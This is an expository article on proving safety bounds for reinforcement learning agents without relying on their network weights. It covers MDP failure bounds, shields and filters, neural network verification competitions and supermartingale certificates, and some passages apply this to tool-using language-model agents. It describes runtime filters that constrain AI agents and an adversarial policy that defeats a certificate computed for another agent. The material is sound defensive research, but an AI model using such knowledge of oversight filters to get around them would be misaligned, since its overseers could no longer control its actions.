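# Guarantees for reinforcement learning agents that hold whatever neural network they use

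## Why can a theorem about an agent ignore its neural network?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the outcome. Training adjusts the agent to earn more reward. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to board games, robots, driving and energy systems, and AI companies use it to train language models that carry out tasks with software tools.

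An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. In most modern systems, a neural network computes the policy, taking in a description of the situation and returning a probability for each action. Large networks have billions of numerical weights, and proofs that work through those weights soon need more computing time than is available. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reports that, in the worst case, the computation needed for exact checking grows exponentially with the size of the network.

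A representation-agnostic guarantee is a statement about an agent's behaviour that is proved without assumptions about how a computer stores or computes the policy, including any network weights. The proof may start from a model of the environment, the policy's outputs when queried, or just a record of test runs. Much of the mathematics is older than deep learning and comes from operations research, control theory, and probabilistic model checking, the automated analysis of random systems against formal requirements.

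Theorems that ignore an agent's neural network have a new use with agents built on language models. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, observe that operators replace the underlying model within months, so a safety argument tied to one model soon becomes obsolete. An argument that doesn't depend on the model does not become obsolete for that reason.

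### The environment, the policy and the chain they form

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, define it by a finite set of states, including an initial state, and a finite set of actions, with at least one action available in each state. For each state s and available action a, the model also gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. Labels mark the states that matter, such as a goal or a hazard. In reinforcement learning, the model also includes a reward function. A failure probability is the chance that the agent ever enters an unsafe state, within a set number of steps or at any time, and it does not depend on the reward function.

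Most of what follows uses the example of a robot that has to get from a start point to a goal. It can cross a narrow ledge or take a detour that often leads it back to the start.

| Action at the start | Reaches the goal | Returns to the start | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Detour | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 |

The episode ends when the robot reaches the goal or falls. So the MDP has three states, and the robot makes a decision in only one of them.

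Even in this example, a robot can get more reward by acting less safely. Suppose the designer gives the robot a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.1 per move. A robot that always crosses the ledge gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80 on average. One that always takes the detour reaches the goal in 98% of episodes, but it needs 1.96 moves on average and gets only 0.78. Training on this reward therefore favors the ledge, where the robot falls about five times as often as on the detour. This happens even when training works correctly, which is one reason to want a separate statement about falls.

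In its most general form a policy may use everything that has happened so far. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a work on agents in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016)

A policy is a function from histories to probability distributions over actions, and an agent is usually treated as the same thing as its policy. π(a | h) is the probability that the policy takes action a after history h. A policy is memoryless if its action probabilities depend only on the current state, and deterministic if it always gives one action probability 1. A network that reads only the current state computes a memoryless policy. A language model that rereads its whole transcript before each tool call computes a policy with memory, usually a randomised one.

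Once the policy is fixed, only chance determines how the MDP moves between states. The resulting random process is called the induced Markov chain. For a memoryless policy, the probability of moving from s to s′ is the sum over actions of π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a). For example, a robot that chooses between the ledge and the detour by tossing a fair coin goes from the start to the goal with probability 0.7, back to the start with probability 0.245, and off the edge with probability 0.055. If the policy has memory, the chain has to run over histories instead of states, so *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) treats the induced chain as infinite.

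### Where the network enters

A trajectory is one complete record of states and actions. Write hₜ for the history up to step t and μ(s₀) for the probability of starting in s₀. The probability of the trajectory s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₙ is then

μ(s₀) × π(a₀ | h₀) × P(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | h₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁).

The factors marked P belong to the environment, and those marked π are the network's outputs. The network's weights, layers and training history affect the product only through those outputs.

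The argument so far covers finite trajectories, but "the robot never falls" is a statement about unlimited time. The lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem*, by Csaba Szepesvári, extend the argument using a standard result of measure theory, that the probabilities of all finite beginnings of a trajectory determine the probability of every event over infinite trajectories. The probabilities of the finite beginnings depend only on μ, P and π, so the probabilities of these events do too.

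In the robot's case the product is short enough to work through by hand. Let p be the probability that the robot picks the ledge each time it stands at the start. The trajectory "detour, back to start, ledge, fall" has probability (1 − p) × 0.49 × p × 0.1, which is about 1.2% for the coin-tossing robot. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) defines the probability of reaching a set of states as the sum of such products over all the paths that get there. Here every path to a fall consists of some number of failed detours and then a fall. Each failed detour contributes a factor r = 0.49(1 − p), and the last move contributes 0.1p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.09p. Adding up the paths gives

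(0.01 + 0.09p) × (1 + r + r² + …) = (0.01 + 0.09p) / (0.51 + 0.49p).

The robot therefore falls with probability 2.0% at p = 0, 7.3% at p = 0.5 and 10% at p = 1. The network's weights, however many there are, affect this probability only through p.

Two networks that give the same action probabilities after every reachable history produce the same distribution over trajectories, so any guarantee about behaviour that holds for one holds for the other. This includes guarantees about falls, the time to the goal, the reward, and the order in which the agent visits places. The two networks can have very different weights. Swapping two hidden units in a network, along with their connections, changes its list of weights but not its outputs. The same guarantees would hold for a lookup table with the same probabilities.

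That claim covers only reachable situations. The networks' outputs may differ wildly in situations that never arise, because those trajectories have probability zero. But which situations arise depends on the environment, so these differences may start to matter if the robots are moved to another building.

The policy-gradient method in reinforcement learning uses the same product. It adjusts a network's weights in the direction that raises expected reward. Teaching material from Hugging Face, a machine-learning company, derives this direction by taking the logarithm of the trajectory's probability, which turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms then drop out of the gradient because they do not contain the weights, so the agent can learn without knowing P. A proof about failure instead keeps the environment's terms and assumes as little as possible about the agent's.

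These guarantees cover whole trajectories, which checks of single decisions cannot do. Marzari and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of check and warn that a policy can be robust at every step and still end in an unsafe state, because small errors compound over a long run.

### The highest and lowest failure probability

The formula in p covers robots that use the same odds every time. A cleverer robot might count its failed detours, or change its odds as it goes. To cover every policy at once, let H(k, s) be the highest probability, over all policies, of entering an unsafe state within k steps from state s, and let L(k, s) be the lowest. Both equal 1 if s is already unsafe. With no steps left, both equal 0 in every other state. For a safe s and k of at least 1,

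H(k, s) = the maximum over available actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · H(k − 1, s′),

L(k, s) = the minimum over available actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · L(k − 1, s′),

where each sum runs over the next states s′. Computing these tables one step at a time, starting from k = 0, is a form of value iteration, a basic algorithm of the field.

For the robot at the start, the ledge always contributes 0.1, and the detour contributes 0.01 plus 0.49 times the previous value. The highest value is 0.1 after one step and stays there, because the detour then gives only 0.01 + 0.049 = 0.059. The lowest value starts at 0.01, rises to 0.0149 and then 0.0173, and approaches 0.0196, the solution of x = 0.01 + 0.49x.

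It is not obvious that these tables match their definition, because the recursion uses only the current state and picks a single action, while the policies it is supposed to cover can use the full history and choose actions at random. Baheri and Wei prove the upper half of the claim by induction on k, and the lower half follows from the same steps with the inequalities reversed.

Take any policy π and any history h that ends in state s. Let F(k, h) be the probability that this policy enters an unsafe state within k further steps. The claim is that

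L(k, s) ≤ F(k, h) ≤ H(k, s).

With k = 0 all three numbers are 1 if s is unsafe and 0 otherwise. If s is unsafe, all three are 1 for every k. Now suppose the claim holds for k − 1 steps, and let s be safe. The policy picks an action and the environment picks a next state, so

F(k, h) = Σ π(a | h) · [ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · F(k − 1, h followed by a and s′) ],

with the outer sum over actions and the inner sum over next states. By assumption, each F inside the bracket is at most H(k − 1, s′). The bracket is therefore at most Σ P(s′ | s, a) · H(k − 1, s′), and H(k, s) is the largest such sum over all available actions. So every bracket is at most H(k, s). F(k, h) is a weighted average of the brackets, with the policy's probabilities as weights, and an average cannot exceed a number that none of its terms exceeds. That proves the upper bound.

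A policy that always takes the maximising action reaches the upper bound exactly, and one that always takes the minimising action reaches the lower bound. Both policies are deterministic and use only the current state and the number of steps left.

In the proof, memory can only change the weights π(a | h), and randomness can only spread them over several actions. Neither changes the brackets' limits. A robot that takes the detour on its first two attempts and the ledge on the third, if it gets that far, falls with probability 0.01 + 0.49 × (0.01 + 0.49 × 0.1), about 3.9%. This probability is still inside the range, although no robot with a constant p of 0 or 1 has it.

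The probability that the robot ever falls is the limit, as k grows, of the probability that it falls within k steps, so the inequalities also hold for unlimited time. Under every policy, the robot's probability of ever falling is between 2.0% and 10%, whether a small network, a language model or a person with a joystick chooses its actions.

Other proofs of the result help show why it holds. Mahajan's *Structural results for MDP* starts from an almost trivial inequality. If a cost depends only on x and a choice z, then picking the best z for each x does at least as well as any rule that also uses an irrelevant y. Applying this backwards from the last step, with the state as x and the past as y, shows that the best controller can ignore all past data. Szepesvári's notes treat discounted reward, in which later rewards count for less. They show that for any policy and starting distribution,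 some memoryless policy has the same discounted frequency of visits to each state-action pair, and so earns the same discounted reward. He attributes this to the Markov property, the assumption that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action.

*The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* treats it as a classical fact that deterministic, memoryless policies attain both the highest and lowest chance of ever reaching a set of states, and that a computer can find both values in time polynomial in the size of the MDP. But Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that for general requirements on the order of events, the best policy may need a finite memory, for instance to track which places it has already visited. One can add that memory to the state and run the same kind of calculation on the larger model.

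Value iteration converges to the highest failure probability from below, so stopping it early may give a figure that is too low and make the agent look safer than it is. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that computes both a lower and an upper bound, and accepts a controller only if the less favourable bound meets the requirement.

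### Every policy, a queried policy, a tested policy

The range from 2.0% to 10% depends only on the robot's MDP, so retraining the network or changing its architecture cannot invalidate it. Model checkers such as PRISM, a widely used tool for this kind of analysis, look for guarantees that cover every policy by default. Kwiatkowska and colleagues define verifying a requirement on an MDP as showing that it holds under all policies. Shields are filters that block or replace an agent's actions according to a rule computed from the model. Heck and colleagues call them "policy-agnostic" because a shield does not depend on which policy it guards.

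Such a general guarantee can be too weak to be useful, because the bound has to cover the worst policy anyone could write, including one that heads straight for the hazard. Baheri and Wei built a grid of 49 cells with an unsafe block of nine in the middle. With no restriction on moves, the worst policy reached the block within 16 steps with probability close to 1, so the bound for this grid is true but worthless as a safety guarantee.

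The usual remedy is to shrink the set of permitted policies. If the robot is forbidden to use the ledge, every remaining policy falls 2.0% of the time. Arya and colleagues do this on a larger scale with lists of rules, written by a language model, that state which actions a controller may take. If the worst case over the remaining policies meets every threshold, so does any controller that follows the rules, whether or not it uses memory or randomisation. In one of their examples, a robot must reach its goals in order with probability at least 0.8. On a new map the rule list guarantees only 0.793, so the system rejects the list.

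Another kind of guarantee covers a single policy that can be queried. If the robot's network outputs p = 0.5 at the start, the formula gives a failure probability of 7.3%, which is far more informative than "between 2.0% and 10%". This method still treats the network as a black box, because it uses only the network's inputs and outputs. However, the result applies only to the network as it was when queried. If further training moves p to 0.6, the failure probability rises to 8.0%.

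Baheri and Wei give a more extreme example in a simulated file system. They computed a certificate for the agent that had produced their logs, a scripted program that never used the dangerous commands. The certificate put the risk at zero and placed no restrictions on actions. An adversarial policy allowed the same actions then caused harm with probability 1. The certificate was never meant to cover that policy, and anyone who replaced the agent but kept the certificate would have had no protection.

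If testers cannot query the policy or have no model of the environment, they can still get a weaker, statistical guarantee from a record of test runs. An agent that fails in 2% of episodes has a probability of 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 4.8%, of completing 150 independent episodes without a failure. After 150 clean runs, a tester can therefore state at a 95% confidence level that the failure probability is below 2%. This means that, over repeated draws of test data, the procedure yields a correct bound at least 95% of the time. Baheri and Wei report this bound for each of seven agents that they ran behind a filter for 150 episodes each. Each bound applies only to the agent tested, under the conditions of the test. The coin-tossing robot would fall about eleven times in 150 episodes, so a test would be very unlikely to yield such a bound for it.

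Baheri and Wei's main result covers every policy that respects their filter, but it too holds only at a stated confidence level, because they estimate the environment's probabilities from logs. Readers therefore have to check separately which policies a guarantee covers and whether chance in the data could have made it false.

### What the environment has to satisfy

The induction used P(s′ | s, a), which treats the next state as depending only on the current state and action. If the state omits something relevant that the policy can see, both the upper and lower bounds fail.

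Suppose half of all days are icy. The robot falls off the ledge with probability 0.2 on an icy day and never on a dry one. The detour's risk is the same in any weather. Averaged over days, the chance of falling from the ledge is still 0.1, so the table of probabilities looks correct. But the robot's camera shows the ice, and the state "start" does not record it. Under a policy that crosses the ledge only on icy days and takes the detour on dry ones, the robot falls with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.0196, or 11.0%, which is above the supposed maximum. Under the reverse policy, it falls 1.0% of the time, which is below the supposed minimum. If the state includes the weather, the recursion gives the correct range of 1.0% to 11.0%.

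In practice, much of the modelling work is choosing such states. Arya and colleagues' grid world has an obstacle that patrols a fixed cycle of cells, so their state records the robot's cell, the goals it has reached, and the obstacle's position. Without the obstacle's position, the chance of a collision would depend on when the robot happened to arrive. For language-model agents, Baheri and Wei replace the transcript with a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has write access, and assume that the rest of the transcript doesn't help predict the next such state. They also show what happens if this assumption is slightly false. If the true next-state distributions for histories that share a state differ by at most η in total absolute difference, widening the calculation to allow for this adds at most Tη/2 to the bound over T steps.

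One could avoid the problem by treating the entire history as the state. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that the history is always enough, and that in a fully general environment nothing simpler is. But then no state ever occurs twice, and the tables of H and L grow as fast as the number of possible histories, so the theorem, though still true, is useless for any long task.

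The proof also used the same P for every policy. Baheri and Wei state this as a separate assumption, under which the next state may depend on the action but not on which controller chose it. The assumption is often plausible for software, since a file system carries out a delete command the same way whoever issues it, but much less plausible when other people are involved.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments that respond to an agent's policy as well as to its actions. Its leading example is a self-driving car. If a company tests a careful driving style on randomly chosen days, when other drivers cannot tell which style they are facing, the style will probably look good. But if the company sells thousands of cars that are known to be careful, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of them. Those drivers are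 then responding to the car's policy, as well as to what the car does at that moment.

An old puzzle that Bell and colleagues formalise shows that the theorem is false in such environments. A man must choose between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo, and will die if he meets Death in the city he chooses. Death knows the man's policy but not the outcome of any coin the man tosses, and waits in each city with the probability that the policy gives to that city. If the man stays in Damascus with probability q, he dies with probability q² + (1 − q)². Either deterministic policy means certain death, while tossing a fair coin saves him half the time. A random policy therefore beats every deterministic one, which the induction rules out for an MDP. The induction fails here when it compares the brackets, because changing the action probabilities also changes the P inside them.

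An MDP can still model some environments that respond to the agent. A pedestrian who steps back when a car accelerates is reacting to an action, and that reaction belongs in P. A driver who has watched the car give way three times is reacting to past events, which the modeller can add to the state. Only a reaction to the policy itself, through reputation, published code or prediction, falls outside the MDP. Bell and colleagues think most real situations are only partly of this kind.

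Bounds on failure can be partly repaired if the reaction can only move the transition probabilities within known limits. The induction still works if it takes the maximum over the probabilities within those limits as well as over actions. For example, if the robot's reputation can raise the chance of a fall from the ledge to as much as 0.15, the upper bound for every policy becomes 15% instead of 10%. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also uses worst-case planning over a set of possible environments, including ones that depend on the policy, but its implementation handles only problems with a single state.

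## How far do proofs that open the network get?

The robot's range of 2.0% to 10% came from its environment alone, so it has to cover every policy. White-box methods can give a tighter range for a particular network by reading its weights to work out what it computes. They can prove facts about infinitely many inputs, which a finite list of queries cannot do without further assumptions.

A white-box verifier is a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and determines whether any input in the region leads to a forbidden output. Marzari and colleagues give the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead, whose network turns laser distance readings into scores for going forward, left or right. The region contains all readings within the sensor's error of the true ones, and an output is forbidden if "forward" has the highest score. The verifier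 either proves that no reading in the region gives "forward" the highest score or returns one that does, called a counterexample.

### A network with two neurons

Most of this work concerns networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), so it is off when z is negative and otherwise passes z on. Take a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and two such units:

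h₁ = max(0, x),  h₂ = max(0, 2x − 1),  y = 2h₁ − 2h₂.

Suppose x is a sensor reading and y is the robot's score for crossing the ledge. The detour always scores 1.2, and the robot takes the action with the higher score. Can any reading make the robot cross the ledge?

An exact solver checks each combination of units being on or off. If both are off, y = 0. If only the first is on, x is between 0 and 0.5 and y = 2x, which is at most 1. If both are on, x is at least 0.5 and y = 2 − 2x, which is also at most 1. The second unit cannot be on alone, because x would have to be both below 0 and above 0.5. So y never exceeds 1, and the robot never takes the ledge.

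Bound propagation avoids listing the cases. In its simplest form, it passes intervals through the network. Here h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between −2 and 2. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether y can exceed 1.2. The upper bound of 2 is loose because reaching it requires h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0, and no single x gives both.

Straight lines in x do better, because they keep track of the shared input. Over the whole region, h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2, and h₂ is at least a(2x − 1) for any slope a between 0 and 1. Therefore

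y ≤ (x + 1) − 2a(2x − 1).

With a = 1/4 the x terms cancel and the bound is 1.5, the lowest that any slope gives. This is still above 1.2, so the verifier splits the region at x = 0. On the left, both units are off and y = 0. On the right, h₁ is exactly x, and the slope a = 1/2 gives y ≤ 1. Both bounds are below 1.2, which proves the claim.

This combination of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound. A bound that excludes every forbidden output is a proof, but one that includes any of them is inconclusive, so the verifier has to split again or stop without an answer.

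### Why the problem is hard

Two units have four on/off patterns, and n units have up to 2ⁿ. For a network of 300 units that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good solvers rule out most patterns without checking each one, but such shortcuts are unlikely to be fast on every instance, because in 2017 Katz and colleagues proved that the verification problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a fast method for every instance would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems, and nobody has found one in decades of trying.

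The hardness half of the proof translates a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to find true/false values that satisfy them all. The network has an input between 0 and 1 for each variable and a unit for each clause. The unit for the clause above is max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c)), which equals 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so it reaches 1 only when every clause holds.

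The two-neuron network rules out inputs such as 0.5, which could otherwise make the first output at least 1 even when the formula has no solution. Between 0 and 1, its output y is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1. A second output adds up the outputs of one such network per variable. The formula then has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a test set built on the same idea, with 100 random formulas of up to 100 variables whose answers the organisers knew in advance. Three tools got all 100 right, so worst-case hardness does not make every instance intractable. SobolBox, a black-box tool that looks for violations by sampling inputs, gave 33 wrong answers. Sampling can easily miss a violation that occupies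 a tiny part of the region.

NP-completeness means that no polynomial-time verifier exists unless P = NP. Whether P = NP is unknown, so NP-completeness does not prove that verification must take exponential time.

### What current tools can solve

The organisers of VNN-COMP, the field's yearly competition, scheduled its seventh edition for July 2026 in Lisbon. In the 2025 edition, seven tools competed on 16 regular sets of problems and 9 extended ones. A tool earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on graphics processors. It tunes the bounds by gradient ascent, much as the slope a was tuned in the example above. Its results on five of the regular sets show where the difficulty lies.

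| Problem set | Parameters in the network | Inputs that vary | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| Image generation (cGAN) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 100% |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 100% |
| Image classification (CORA) | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 85% |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 64.5% |

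Size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The image generators have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, so a verifier can cut the input region into small pieces. The CIFAR-100 networks are much smaller, but the verifier must allow for changes to 3,072 inputs at once. The CIFAR-100 figure understates what the tools can do on ordinary images, because the proposers removed cases that an older method could already prove.

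When researchers first posed the aircraft network problems, some took days to solve and some never finished. In 2025 three tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds each. The answer was a counterexample rather than a proof of safety in 47 of those 186 problems, and in 647 of the 1,080 sentence problems.

The verifiers can also be wrong. On CIFAR-100, a tool called NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 problems while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so at least one tool was wrong on some problems. For larger networks, NNV has a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain its extra proofs. When the organisers allowed for rounding errors of up to one millionth in checking counterexamples, they counted 19 of NNV's results as incorrect. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that violated a requirement on one computer but satisfied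 it on another, because the machines rounded differently.

The largest network in the competition, an image classifier in the extended track, had 138 million parameters, far fewer than the billions in a modern agent. The vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with language models, had at most 76,000 parameters and three layers, after the proposers deliberately shrank them. No problem set required a proof about a whole language model. In the sentence problems, a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers only the small classifier that takes the list as input.

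### From one decision to a long run

A proof about one decision assumes we know which outputs are dangerous. This is easy when an obstacle is straight ahead, but a left turn that is harmless now may leave the robot with no safe move ten steps later. Whether it does depends on the environment, which the single-decision problem leaves out. Only three entries in Marzari and colleagues' table of tools deal with more than one decision.

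To cover a run, a verifier must track the set of states the system could be in. It starts with a box of initial states, bounds the network's actions over that box, applies the equations of motion to get a new box, and repeats. Each step makes the box somewhat larger than necessary, and the next step starts from that enlarged box.

Suppose a robot's position x is between −1 and 1, and its network always moves it halfway back to zero. After one step, the true range is −0.5 to 0.5. But a verifier that treats x and the movement as separate intervals adds [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5] and gets [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps, the verifier's range is about ±58, while the robot is within 0.001 of zero. The better tools use formulas for how the movement depends on x, which slows this growth but doesn't stop it.

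*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four tools on 12 such problems, in which a network controls a simulated system such as a car, a pendulum or a drone. The networks had at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. All four tools proved that a car with adaptive cruise control keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front brakes. A drone with 12 state variables was harder. The tool CORA (distinct from the problem set of the same name) proved in 33 seconds that the drone reaches its target height. CROWN-Reach, which split the initial states into 1,024 boxes, took nearly an hour, and JuliaReach could not prove it.

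Two problems show the limits. In one, a spacecraft approaches another and must stay below a speed limit that depends on its distance. The simulated runs appear to meet this requirement, but no tool has proved it for all the initial states. In the other, a controller balances a pole on a cart, making 500 decisions in ten seconds. Only CORA proved anything about this problem, and only after shrinking the range of each of the four state variables to 40% of its length, which leaves about 2.6% of the original volume of initial states. Overall, the four tools' verdicts were essentially the same as in 2025, although JuliaReach had become several times faster on some problems.

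How a network was trained can matter more than its size. The organisers supplied two controllers with the same architecture for a navigation task. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA took 412 seconds on the first and 2.3 seconds on the second.

The result also depends on how the environment is modelled. The tool immrax models a controller that adjusts its action continuously, while the other three hold each action fixed until the next control step. A network controlling a simple pendulum met its requirement with fixed steps, but in immrax's analysis the same network violated it with continuous adjustment.

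### Certificates for continuous states

These tools cover a few seconds and treat any disturbances as worst cases within fixed limits. If wind gusts are random and very strong ones are possible but rare, a worst-case analysis may reject every controller. A bound on the failure probability over unlimited time would be more useful. The tables of H and L in the previous section give such bounds for finitely many states, but a drone's position and speed can take infinitely many values.

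A certificate replaces the table with one function over states. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a kind called the reach-avoid supermartingale. In probability theory a supermartingale is a random process whose expected next value is never above its current value. Let the next state be f(x, π(x), ω), where x is the current state, π(x) is the policy's action and ω is random noise. The designer marks a target region and an unsafe region, and wants the system to reach the first without entering the second, with probability at least p, where p is below 1. Write λ = 1/(1 − p). A continuous function V is a reach-avoid supermartingale if it meets four conditions:

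1. V(x) is at least 0 everywhere.
2. V(x) is at most 1 at every initial state.
3. V(x) is at least λ at every unsafe state.
4. For some fixed ε > 0, at every state outside the target where V(x) ≤ λ, the expected value of V after the next step is at most V(x) − ε.

We can think of V as a danger level that tends to fall. To see why the conditions give the bound, we can stop each run as soon as it enters the target or V reaches λ. V starts at 1 or less, falls by at least ε per step on average, and is never negative. So a run lasts at most 1/ε steps on average, and therefore stops with probability 1.

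Let q be the probability that a run stops because V reached λ. The expected value of V at the end is at least qλ, since V is never negative. It is also at most 1, since V only falls on average. Therefore q ≤ 1/λ = 1 − p. All other runs end in the target without passing through an unsafe state, because V is at least λ in every unsafe state.

If the robot from the previous section always takes the detour, it has a certificate V that equals 0 at the goal, 1 at the start and 50 after a fall. From the start, the expected value of V after one move is 0.49 × 1 + 0.01 × 50 = 0.99, so condition 4 holds with ε = 0.01. The probability of a fall is therefore at most 1/50, or 2%. The exact probability is 1.96%.

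The same function fails for a robot that takes the ledge, because the expected value after one move is 0.1 × 50 = 5. If V is instead 9.9 after a fall, the expected value is 0.99 for the ledge and 0.589 for the detour. Condition 4 then holds for both actions, and therefore for any mixture of them, so every policy falls with probability at most 10.1%. A certificate can therefore cover all policies if condition 4 holds for every available action. Like other worst-case bounds, the resulting bound can be loose for safer policies.

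The stochastic barrier function, an older and related tool, has no target and allows ε = 0. It bounds the chance of ever entering an unsafe state but does not guarantee that the system reaches a target.

### Where the dependence on the network returns

The theorem about V holds for any policy, and only condition 4 involves the policy. If there are finitely many states, a checker could query the policy in each one and test the condition. But when states are continuous, the condition must hold at infinitely many of them, and testing it on a grid doesn't show whether it holds between the grid points.

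Žikelić and colleagues close the gaps with Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. Let L_V, L_f and L_π be the constants of the certificate, the environment and the policy. Suppose that every state lies within a distance τ of some grid point. Moving from the grid point to the state changes V by at most L_V·τ. It changes the policy's action by at most L_π·τ, the next state by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ, and the next value of V by at most L_V·L_f(1 + L_π)τ. So it is enough to show that, at each grid point, V falls on average by more than τK, where

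K = L_V · (L_f · (L_π + 1) + 1).

Žikelić and colleagues compute the constant L_π from the policy's weights, so the check is white-box even though the theorem is not. The check also takes a lot of computation. If L_V = 5, L_f = 1 and L_π = 10, then K = 60, and a certificate that falls by 0.1 per step needs a τ below 1/600. That means about 360,000 grid points for a unit square and well over 10¹⁶ for a six-dimensional unit cube. Žikelić and colleagues add a penalty during training to keep the constants small.

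Their method trains two networks together, one for the policy and one for V. A verifier then looks for states that violate the conditions, and training resumes with those states added. In their experiments, both networks had two hidden layers of 128 units. The method certified success probabilities of 93.3% for a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% for an inverted pendulum and 90.4% for a task with two obstacles.

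A second experiment is more relevant to certifying a network that already exists. Žikelić and colleagues took briefly trained policies, kept them fixed and trained only the certificate. This failed on all three tasks. When the method could also change the policy, it certified 96.7% on the first system and 80.9% on the obstacle task, but still failed on the pendulum. Much of the method's success therefore came from adjusting the policy to suit the proof. The failures do not show that the method cannot certify good fixed policies, because these policies had little training and may simply have been bad.

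The same group later derived a stronger guarantee from the same certificates in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023). A system that moves a limited distance per step needs at least some number N of steps to become unsafe, and V tends to shrink during all of them. If V falls on average to at most a fraction γ of its value at each step, the bound on the failure probability improves from 1/λ to γᴺ/λ. In one of the paper's examples, with λ = 100, the guaranteed success probability rises from 99% to 99.87%.

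They then tried a nine-room floor plan in which a noisy agent must cross from one corner to the opposite one without touching a wall. Their earlier method certified nothing for the whole journey, so they split it into stages, trained a policy for each, and found a route whose three stages had certified success probabilities of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%. Multiplying these gives a certified probability of about 33% for the whole route. The agent probably does much better than that, since none of the runs they plotted hit a wall.

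More recent tools are better at checking certificates. VNN-COMP 2025 included safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Each problem combined the certificate, the policy and the environment's equations in one network of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 cases, proving six certificates valid and finding errors in the other six. NeuralSAT, the competition's runner-up, settled ten. Marzari and colleagues conclude that methods that learn certificates move the burden of verification without removing it. This seems right, because someone still has to check the learned certificate, which is itself a network.

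### Certificates computed on a learned model

Everything so far assumes that the environment's probabilities are known. In practice they are often estimated from data, so a certificate may be valid for the estimated model but not for the real one. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) studies when a certificate for the estimated model also holds for the real one. It covers systems with finitely many states and a fixed policy, and a simpler requirement, that the system reaches a target with probability 1. The certificate for this requirement is a ranking supermartingale, a nonnegative function that falls by at least ε on average with each step from a state outside the target.

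Their first result is that no algorithm can guarantee a correct certificate, at a given confidence level, from a number of samples that depends only on the numbers of states and actions. Suppose the only way to the target is a transition with probability 1 in 10,000. After 10,000 attempts, there is a 37% chance that it has never occurred, and until it does, the data look the same as data from a system that is stuck forever. Whatever the number of samples, the transition could be too rare to show up reliably. The same limit applies to checking a certificate that someone else supplies.

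Knowing a lower bound on all the nonzero probabilities removes the obstacle. With such a bound, Akshay and colleagues estimate the model and use the expected number of steps to the target as the certificate. In the estimated model, this number falls by exactly 1 per step on average. Let B be its largest value, and let η be the sum of all the errors in the estimated probabilities. Replacing the estimated probabilities with the true ones changes the expected next value by at most Bη. In the true environment, the certificate therefore still falls by at least 1 − Bη per step on average, and it is valid whenever 1 − Bη is positive.

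For the robot on the detour, the expected number of moves until the episode ends is 1.96. If the true chance of returning to the start is 0.59 instead of 0.49, and the chance of reaching the goal is 0.40 instead of 0.50, then η = 0.2. The formula then guarantees a fall of at least 0.61 per move, and the actual fall is 0.80.

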